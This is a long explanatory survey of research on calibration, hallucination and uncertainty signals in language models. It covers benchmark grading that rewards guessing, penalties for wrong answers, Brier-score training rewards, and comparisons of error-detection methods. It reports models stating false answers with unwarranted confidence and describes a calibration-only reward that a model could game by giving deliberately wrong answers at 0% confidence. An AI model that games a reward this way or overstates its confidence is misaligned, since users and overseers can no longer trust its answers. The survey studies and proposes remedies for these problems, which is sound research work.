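Everyday hedging was harder to teach. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) trained GPT-3 to add an expression of doubt when its top token had a low probability. Its answers were right 74% of the time with the hedge and 83% without it. A version trained to add expressions of certainty instead was right 79% of the time with or without them, so they carried no information about whether an answer was right.

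### Asking without training

In most later studies, researchers simply asked the model how confident it was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these studies. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that language models were overconfident when asked to state their confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in models trained on human preferences, stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities. These findings are compatible, since stated confidence can be too high and still be better calibrated than the token probabilities.

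Reasoning hasn't clearly solved the problem. According to the same review, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were overconfident too, and that deeper reasoning could make them more so. But both they and Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that a model could improve its calibration by reflecting on its own reasoning.

Results vary widely between models. Damani and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without further training, for answers and confidences on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It was right 39.7% of the time, and its stated confidences were far too high (ECE 0.53) and almost useless for finding errors (AUROC 0.54). The newer reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested were much better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

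### What preference training does to token probabilities

Pretraining minimises the log loss, a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities, but training on human preferences rewards high-scoring answers regardless of the probability the model gave them.

Suppose a pretrained model is well calibrated and gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model samples from these probabilities, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers A, the expected reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

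Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with strength β, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and r the reward. In the special case where the reward rises in proportion to the log of the starting probability, r = c log π₀, this becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. With an exponent of 2.5 and two possible answers, a probability of 60% becomes 73%, and 90% becomes 99.6%. Dividing the logits by 1 + c/β restores the original probabilities.

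A short experiment by Kadavath and colleagues is consistent with this. Their preference-trained models looked badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three tests. Since one temperature worked for all three, the training seems to have sharpened the probabilities fairly uniformly. The researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature can repair. For example, if raters prefer a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, the reward no longer follows the probabilities the model started with. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists such rewards among the causes of overconfidence.

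The best-known example is GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report that compare the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A to D with how often those letters were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was less so. The charts cover one model and one question format, and they don't show whether adjusting the temperature would have restored its calibration.

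Repeating the comparison requires token probabilities from before and after training, and outsiders rarely have these for commercial models. Most of the available evidence on recent models is about what they write, including whether they ever write "I don't know".

### Why a pretrained model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute models' confident false answers partly to pretraining and partly to the way finished models are graded.

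The part about pretraining builds on Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Consider a task in which a classifier sees statements, half of them valid and half random plausible errors, and has to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as this classifier, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

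error rate of the language model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For a birthday that never appears in the training data, the classifier can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small. If δ is small too, nearly all the birthdays that the model produces for such people are wrong.

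The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of such statements in real text. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if δ were large, the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities.

The theorem also gives a rough estimate of how often a pretrained model will invent facts. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. The model has no way to know these, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely makes mistakes about facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries.

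A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because real text rarely answers that way. So a model can stop inventing birthdays only by departing from the probabilities of real text. This makes the loss of calibration after preference training less alarming, since some of it may result from learning to abstain. It doesn't excuse poor stated confidence, because a model can decline to give dates it doesn't know and still be right 90% of the time when it says "90%".

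### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 5 right and scores 65, but gives 35 false answers. Under this grading, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

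"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing some false statements.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

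### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), for some threshold t. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, for t = 0.75 it costs 3, and for t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the cost for 0.75 as 2.)

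Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can decide whether guessing is worth the risk. Otherwise, which model is best depends on a threshold that only the grader knows. They also want these rules in the main benchmarks, because developers pay less attention to separate tests for false answers.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four models from 2025. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

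| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 |

The four models differed greatly in how often they abstained. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined to answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the time. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that this is not a controlled comparison, and newer models have since replaced all four.

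When the prompt told Claude Opus 4.5 that there was no penalty, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If the extra right answers came from questions it had previously declined, it could answer a little over a quarter of those correctly, compared with 55% of the questions it had chosen to answer. It therefore tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong.

The models also responded to a stated penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. Under that rule, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 without the instruction to 0.18 with it, Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the penalty implied that the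 model should answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

### Objections to the incentive argument

The mathematics of the penalty is not in doubt, but it is less clear that benchmarks are the reason models guess. To support that claim, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested.

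This shows that scoring by accuracy discourages one particular safeguard, but not that developers would produce different models if they used different benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily test that. Developers also seem to have considerable freedom already, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini abstained often while the usual benchmarks still rewarded guessing. At least one developer, Anthropic, has begun to publish a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

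Guessing may also have causes that a new benchmark wouldn't remove. If human raters prefer confident replies, preference training rewards confidence directly. Reasoning models are often trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This favours guessing for the same reason the benchmarks do, but it affects the model during training.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in their prompts. A model could learn to follow stated penalties on tests and still guess in ordinary conversations, where it has to estimate how much harm an error would do. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A reply such as "some time in autumn" may be more useful than either a wrong date or no answer.

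They argue that larger models with web search won't eliminate the problem, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public, and guessing on those is still rewarded.

A harder problem is that a penalty gives a model an incentive to use the information it has about its own errors, but adds no new information. The negative scores at the higher penalties suggest that instructions alone are not enough and models need training to judge how likely their answers are to be correct.

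### Rewarding an honest percentage

Damani and colleagues put the incentive into the training reward. Their model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence, which is the Brier score of a single answer:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

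p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

When the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. The model therefore still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.09.

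Including correctness in the reward matters because, with the squared error alone, a model could get the best possible reward by always giving deliberately wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0%. Each such answer would earn 0, while a well-calibrated confidence of 60% would earn −0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration have this weakness.

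The log loss can't replace the squared error, even with the correctness term. Its expected penalty for an honest 60% is 0.67, more than the average correctness reward of 0.60, so the absurd answer again scores higher. This happens whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. The squared error avoids the problem because it can never exceed 1.

Since p² is never negative, this reward never gives the model a reason to abstain. The model always gives its best answer along with a confidence, and each user decides which answers to ignore. If the confidences are calibrated, a user for whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good can ignore every answer below 75%.

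### Familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs and asks for an answer that combines facts from two of them. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that many were hard or impossible to answer from the text. Then they tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

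| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model as confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

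The model trained only on correctness seems to have stated about 100% confidence for nearly every answer. On HotpotQA, its ECE equals its error rate of 37% and its AUROC is exactly 0.50, as they would be if it always stated 100%. The same is true on the new tasks, where the training barely changed accuracy but made the stated confidence worse.

Including stated confidence in the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Discrimination improved less. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, while a model that always stated 62% would score about 0.24 with an ECE near zero. On new tasks the trained model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, which is too much to use the percentages as they stand. Its ability to rank answers by confidence declined much less, with an AUROC of 0.68.

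Training on mathematics gave a less favourable result. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the combined reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, with almost no loss of accuracy, and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. But the separate classifier ranked the mathematical answers better than the model trained with the combined reward did (0.78 against 0.67). A version first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis ranked them as well as the classifier did, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

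Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the written analysis or the reward. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and it used fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such an analysis lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. So the reward matters much more than the instruction to reflect.

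All these results come from one model with 7 billion weights and from questions whose answers a program can check. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the final answer.

### Stated confidence and internal signals

A model can have useful information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The clearest example is the model that Damani and colleagues trained only on correctness. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, but the average token probability in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than any other signal they tested. Those probabilities were still far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, so they were useful only for ranking answers. On mathematics, their AUROC was only 0.52, probably because the model had already reached an answer during its reasoning.

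Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. They report that these percentages didn't simply reproduce the model's token probabilities, and that simple cues such as the size of the numbers in a question couldn't explain them. The percentages also did better than the token probabilities on questions with several right answers.

The SimpleQA experiment suggests that recent models also don't use all the available information about their uncertainty when they decide whether to answer. Even when the prompt included a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, comparing two of a model's answers and abstaining if they conflicted raised every model's score, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 and from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. The conflicts indicated uncertainty that hadn't led the model to abstain when it answered only once.

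Stated confidences can also conflict. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers across several attempts should add up to at most 100%. After training with the confidence reward, the sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other tasks. They were still much closer to 100% than the sums from the model trained only on correctness.

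## How well the signals find errors in language models

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A program withholds the 300 answers with the lowest confidence, and 200 of them turn out to be wrong. Of the 700 answers that remain, 600 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to about 86%. But users also lose the 100 right answers that the program withheld.

Withholding 300 answers at random would remove about 90 errors and leave accuracy at 70%. A perfect signal would remove all 300 errors and raise accuracy to 100%. The signal in the example therefore gains about 16 of the 30 possible points, or 52%. The prediction–rejection ratio from the CoCoA tests, or PRR for short, makes this comparison for every share of withheld answers. One plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share withheld, and measures the area under the curve:

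PRR = (area for the signal − area for random withholding) / (area for perfect withholding − area for random withholding)

A signal that tends to withhold the better answers has a negative PRR.

PRR can use graded quality scores, which helps with translations and summaries because few of them are simply right or wrong. AUROC requires a cut-off between right and wrong. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, object that researchers have chosen these cut-offs arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

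PRR has a similar problem because papers can stop the curve at different points, so one signal can have two different PRRs. Goloburda and colleagues stop at 75% withheld, since a system that withholds nearly everything has no practical use. In the example, the area between the perfect and random curves is about 0.25 over the whole range and 0.17 up to 75%.

### Short answers and long ones

LM-Polygraph is a software library that runs nearly 30 uncertainty methods on the same tasks. Vashurin and colleagues used it to test two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, on questions about conversations (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), translation into English, and short news summaries. The table shows PRRs by answer length in characters. AlignScore, a model that compares each answer with a reference, scored answer quality. SAR is a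 sampling method that gives more weight to the words and samples that matter most to the meaning.

| | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Deg | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

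For the shortest answers, such as the letter of an exam option, sampling adds no information, because the model already gives a probability for each letter. Vashurin and colleagues recommend token probabilities for short answers and sampling for long ones.

The high values for longer answers call for some caution because each length group mixes tasks, and translations and summaries in these tests have similar lengths. If AlignScore values are lower for one of these two tasks, a signal can have a high PRR just because it differs between translations and summaries. In the CoCoA tests, which scored each task separately, Deg had a PRR of only 0.34 on translations and 0.19 on summaries. Those tests used other models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

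The results for individual tasks are less consistent than those in the table. On MMLU, sequence probability was the best method for Stable LM and the second best for Mistral. Sampling methods did well on CoQA and trivia but had no clear advantage in mathematics. On summaries, most methods based on token probabilities were no better than withholding outputs at random.

Methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data did poorly in almost every case. A model can answer a question wrongly even when the question closely resembles its training data.

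P(True) was usually no better than random either. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that these models are too small to judge their own knowledge. They also tested GPT-4o-mini and chat versions of both models, using only the text of the replies. In these tests, stated confidence was the best signal on MMLU, but sampling worked better on CoQA and trivia.

### Trivia, mathematics and code

In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods and also compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. The table gives AUROCs for one of the five models they tested, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's own judgement of its answer.

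| | Trivia, direct | Trivia, reasoning | Mathematics, direct | Mathematics, reasoning | Code, direct | Code, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
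| BSDetector | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

BSDetector has both the best and the worst score in the table, both on the same mathematics problems. The published scores imply that the model got about 4% of these problems right when it answered directly and about 83% when it reasoned first. Many of the correct direct answers were probably lucky guesses, and no signal can tell a lucky guess from a wrong one.

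The scores for stated confidence and P(True) on direct answers in mathematics can't be fairly compared with the other methods' scores. Ou and colleagues also report each method's accuracy averaged over all shares of withheld answers. If 4% of the answers are right, even a method that withholds every wrong answer before any right one averages only about 0.17. The paper reports 0.31 for stated confidence and 0.38 for P(True), so these two methods must have been scored on different, more accurate answers, perhaps because their prompts were different.

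On code, Deg and semantic entropy find this model's errors no better than chance. Both compare programs as text, using a classifier made for ordinary sentences. Two correct programs can look quite different, while one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches a correct one. With only 164 test problems, the standard errors are about 5 points, so small differences on code could be noise.

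How well a signal finds errors depends as much on the model as on the task. For direct answers to trivia questions, Deg had an AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, 0.76 on Qwen3 and 0.57 on DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the three. P(True) scored 0.86 on Qwen3 but 0.49 on Llama. Deg's low score on DeepSeek-V3 would make sense if most of a strong model's remaining errors are the same in every sample, because agreement between samples can't reveal such errors.

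Ou and colleagues rank Deg and EigV first overall, but their ranking averages seven measures over four small models. Three of the measures concern calibration, and others rise with the model's accuracy. A method that ranks lower overall could be better at finding errors in a particular model's trivia answers, as the results for P(True) on Qwen3 show.

### Spread without error

Comparing samples can suggest an error where there is none if a question has several right answers. Asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model might produce "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Both answers are right, but the semantic entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the model split evenly between a right answer and a wrong one.

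Goloburda and colleagues tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks the context needed to answer it. GPT-5 made the sets by rewriting existing questions, and people checked them. When a question lacks context, a reply counts as right only if the model asks for clarification. The table shows average PRRs over their five models. Semantic density is another method that combines token probabilities with agreement between samples.

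| | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with missing context | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse on questions that had several right answers or lacked context. Semantic density and stated confidence, the two best methods on ordinary questions, declined the most when several answers were right. A ranking based only on ordinary questions would therefore have put the wrong methods at the top for a realistic mix of questions.

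The fall in stated confidence is surprising, because a model can be sure that "Royalists" is correct no matter how often it would have said "Parliamentarians" instead. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage, and these percentages did better than token probabilities on questions with several right answers. The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested had no such training, which may explain the difference.

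Missing context can cause the opposite problem, in which a model's samples agree even though it should have asked for clarification. For example, if someone asks who won the final without saying which one, the model may assume the same final every time.

### Can a signal allow for ambiguity?

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to improve the signals by also estimating whether each question is ambiguous. In one of their examples, "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both acceptable answers to the question of what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. They found that errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose for clear questions, while the error rate changed little for ambiguous ones.

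Their main method trains two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. A separate classifier estimates the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and the final score is a mixture:

score = (1 − a) × score from the network for clear questions + a × score from the network for ambiguous questions

Each network's score is the log-odds of an error. Suppose the samples disagree strongly, and the network for clear questions gives 2, a probability of 88%, while the network for ambiguous questions gives −1. If a, the weight on the network for ambiguous questions, is 0.8, the weighted average is −0.4, and the probability of an error falls to 40%.

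They tested six uncertainty measures on five models. Using ambiguity labels raised the PRR of some individual measures by more than 10 points, or 0.10 on the scale used above. Some versions used the true labels, which a deployed system wouldn't have, and others used the classifier's predictions. The method also has to be trained on many answers already marked right or wrong, so its results show how much a trained error predictor gains from knowing about ambiguity. Someone who uses semantic entropy without training can't expect the same gain.

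Ambiguity is hard to recognise. On AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have several readings, semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden state reached 0.71 to 0.73. Semantic entropy's low score suggests that ambiguous questions often fail to produce much extra spread in the answers, perhaps because the model settles on one reading.

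Tomov and colleagues make a more general argument in *The Illusion of Certainty*. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the paper proves that scores based on agreement or on ensembles are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. In its experiments, the performance of such scores fell nearly to chance on ambiguous questions.

A model may give two answers a probability of 50% each because of missing knowledge about which one is right, or because both are right. Any score computed from these probabilities alone must be the same in both cases. A single softmax output has the same problem, and so does an ensemble whose members all give 50% to each answer. If only one answer can be right, the spread is informative because it must come from missing knowledge.

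### When the grader makes the signal look good

Most of these comparisons use a program to decide which answers are right, and the program makes mistakes. Random mistakes make every signal look worse. If a program randomly mislabels 10% of the 1,000 answers in the opening example, even a perfect signal has a measured AUROC of only about 0.87.

Grading mistakes that correlate with a confidence signal can make the signal look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, all of them right. The grader accepts every short answer but rejects 30 of the long ones because of their extra words. A confidence score based only on shortness then has an AUROC of 0.79, even though the model made no errors. Sequence probability falls as answers get longer, so this kind of grader could inflate its AUROC too.

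Older tests often used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It gives "The drug is not safe" a score of 0.89 against the reference "The drug is safe". Vashurin and colleagues recommend AlignScore because it agrees better with human judgements, and they report results from both. One method, conditional PMI, compares the probability of the generated words with and without the source text. On summaries, it beat all other methods by a wide margin under ROUGE-L but not under AlignScore.

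The choice of grader also changed the ranking for translation. Under COMET, a standard score for translations, no method clearly won, though simple token probabilities did best for Mistral. Under AlignScore, sampling methods that use an entailment classifier to compare answers clearly won. AlignScore also judges whether one text supports another, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. It could just as well be detecting real errors that COMET misses, and human grading would be needed to tell.

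Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, although researchers usually treat the dataset as unambiguous. If the answer key lists only one of two right answers, a model that alternates between them is marked wrong about half the time. Its samples also disagree, so semantic entropy is credited with predicting the model's errors when the answer key is actually incomplete.

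Vashurin and colleagues point out that many papers also leave out sequence probability, a simple baseline that is hard to beat on short answers. They criticise labelling text from one model and then measuring the probability that another model assigns to it. The second model might never have written that text, so the probability is weak evidence of how well the method works on that model's own answers.

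Results also transfer poorly between models, even on the same dataset. On trivia, P(True) was close to useless for the models in LM-Polygraph but was the best method in the table for Qwen3. The two studies used different prompts and graders, so the models may not be the only reason for the difference. Signals that need training also transfer poorly to new datasets, as P(IK) and the probes did when researchers moved them from trivia to mathematics.

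### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A single uncertainty score is of little use for a long text. Vashurin and colleagues had Mistral write biographies of 100 people, which contained 2,499 claims. About 20% of the claims were unsupported, or roughly five per biography. Withholding every biography with an unsupported claim would leave hardly any, but flagging the doubtful claims could help a reader.

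They tested this in four languages, with GPT-4 labelling each claim as supported or unsupported. Their best method, *claim-conditioned probability* or CCP, looks at the other words the model might have written at each point and asks whether they would change the claim. For "She was born in 1934", the alternative "1935" counts as doubt, but a different phrase for "was born" doesn't. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unsupported claims:

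| | English, Mistral | English, Jais | Arabic, Jais | Russian, Vikhr | Chinese, Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims unsupported | 20.5% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| Probability of the claim's tokens | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Ignoring uncertainty about wording helps in every column, much as grouping answers by meaning helps semantic entropy. But even CCP misses many errors. Some of these apparent misses may be mistakes by the grader, GPT-4, which matched human labels on 98% of English claims from Mistral but only 89% of claims in each of the other languages.

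Vashurin and colleagues left out sampling methods here because other samples may not mention the same claims. Asking questions about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues do, would avoid this problem but require several more model calls per claim.

### Errors that spread

The claims in a text also depend on one another. Suppose a model writing a biography names the wrong university and then the city where that university is. The model predicts each token from everything it has already written, including its mistakes. Given the wrong university, the city is almost certain, so its tokens have a high probability and a signal based on them misses the error. A program that checks each claim separately, without the earlier text, is more likely to catch the wrong city.

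The same thing can happen in a chain of reasoning, or when an agent, a model that acts through tools, takes many steps. Ou and colleagues describe uncertainty in reasoning as something that builds up from step to step. For a task in which every step must be right, the chance of success is

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

Calibration that is good enough for single answers can be poor for long tasks. If each of 20 steps has a 97% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the whole task succeeds 54% of the time. A signal that gives 99% for each step is off by only 2 points per step, but it implies an 82% chance of success for the whole task.

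False alarms also add up over many steps. If a monitor wrongly stops 5% of correct steps, and these alarms are independent, it interrupts 64% of flawless 20-step runs. A threshold suited to single questions may make an agent that takes this many steps unusable.

The formula overestimates the risk of failure for agents that can notice and undo mistakes. For example, a failed software test gives a coding agent new evidence about an earlier step. The formula underestimates the risk if a run can fail even though each step was reasonable, for instance because the agent misunderstood the task. Signals for agents therefore have to be compared with the outcomes of whole runs. Ou and colleagues' tests of written reasoning don't show how well a signal works for agents, because their tasks end in one answer and involve no actions whose effects change the next step.

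### What conformal prediction guarantees

A good ranking doesn't show how often the accepted answers will be right. Vashurin and colleagues convert raw scores into readable confidence values by fitting a rising curve to answers of known quality. The curve keeps the answers in the same order, so the PRR stays about the same, but the confidence is only an estimate.

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee, though for a set of answers instead of a single one. In its simplest form, for questions with listed options:

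1. Take n questions with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute a score that is high when the model finds the right answer unlikely, such as 1 minus its probability.
3. Sort the scores. For a coverage of 1 − α, let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, return every option with a score of at most q.

With 99 questions and a coverage of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer.

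The guarantee doesn't require the model to be calibrated or even accurate. It still holds when the signal is poor, but the sets get larger. A set with all four options of an exam question always contains the right answer, but it is useless because it doesn't rule anything out.

The guarantee requires the old and new questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Questions drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. This condition fails if users start asking about new topics or if the developer replaces the model without repeating the calibration. An agent's successive steps generally aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before, but whole tasks drawn from the same source may be.

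The 90% coverage is also an average over questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, the average is still 90% when the sets for the other 20% contain it only 58% of the time. A user who mostly asks hard questions therefore gets coverage well below 90%.

Free text adds another difficulty, because nobody can list every possible answer. Methods such as ConU, which Ou and colleagues include in their comparison, choose a set from a model's sampled answers instead. If the samples contain a right answer for only 80% of the questions, no set chosen from them can reach 90% coverage. Consistent errors therefore limit the coverage these methods can guarantee, just as they limit semantic entropy.

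The "coverage" column in Ou and colleagues' results measures the average error rate as the share of answered questions changes, so it doesn't test this guarantee. Its values are almost exactly 1 minus the average accuracy in another column. Testing the guarantee would mean counting how often the sets contain the right answer and measuring how large they have to be.
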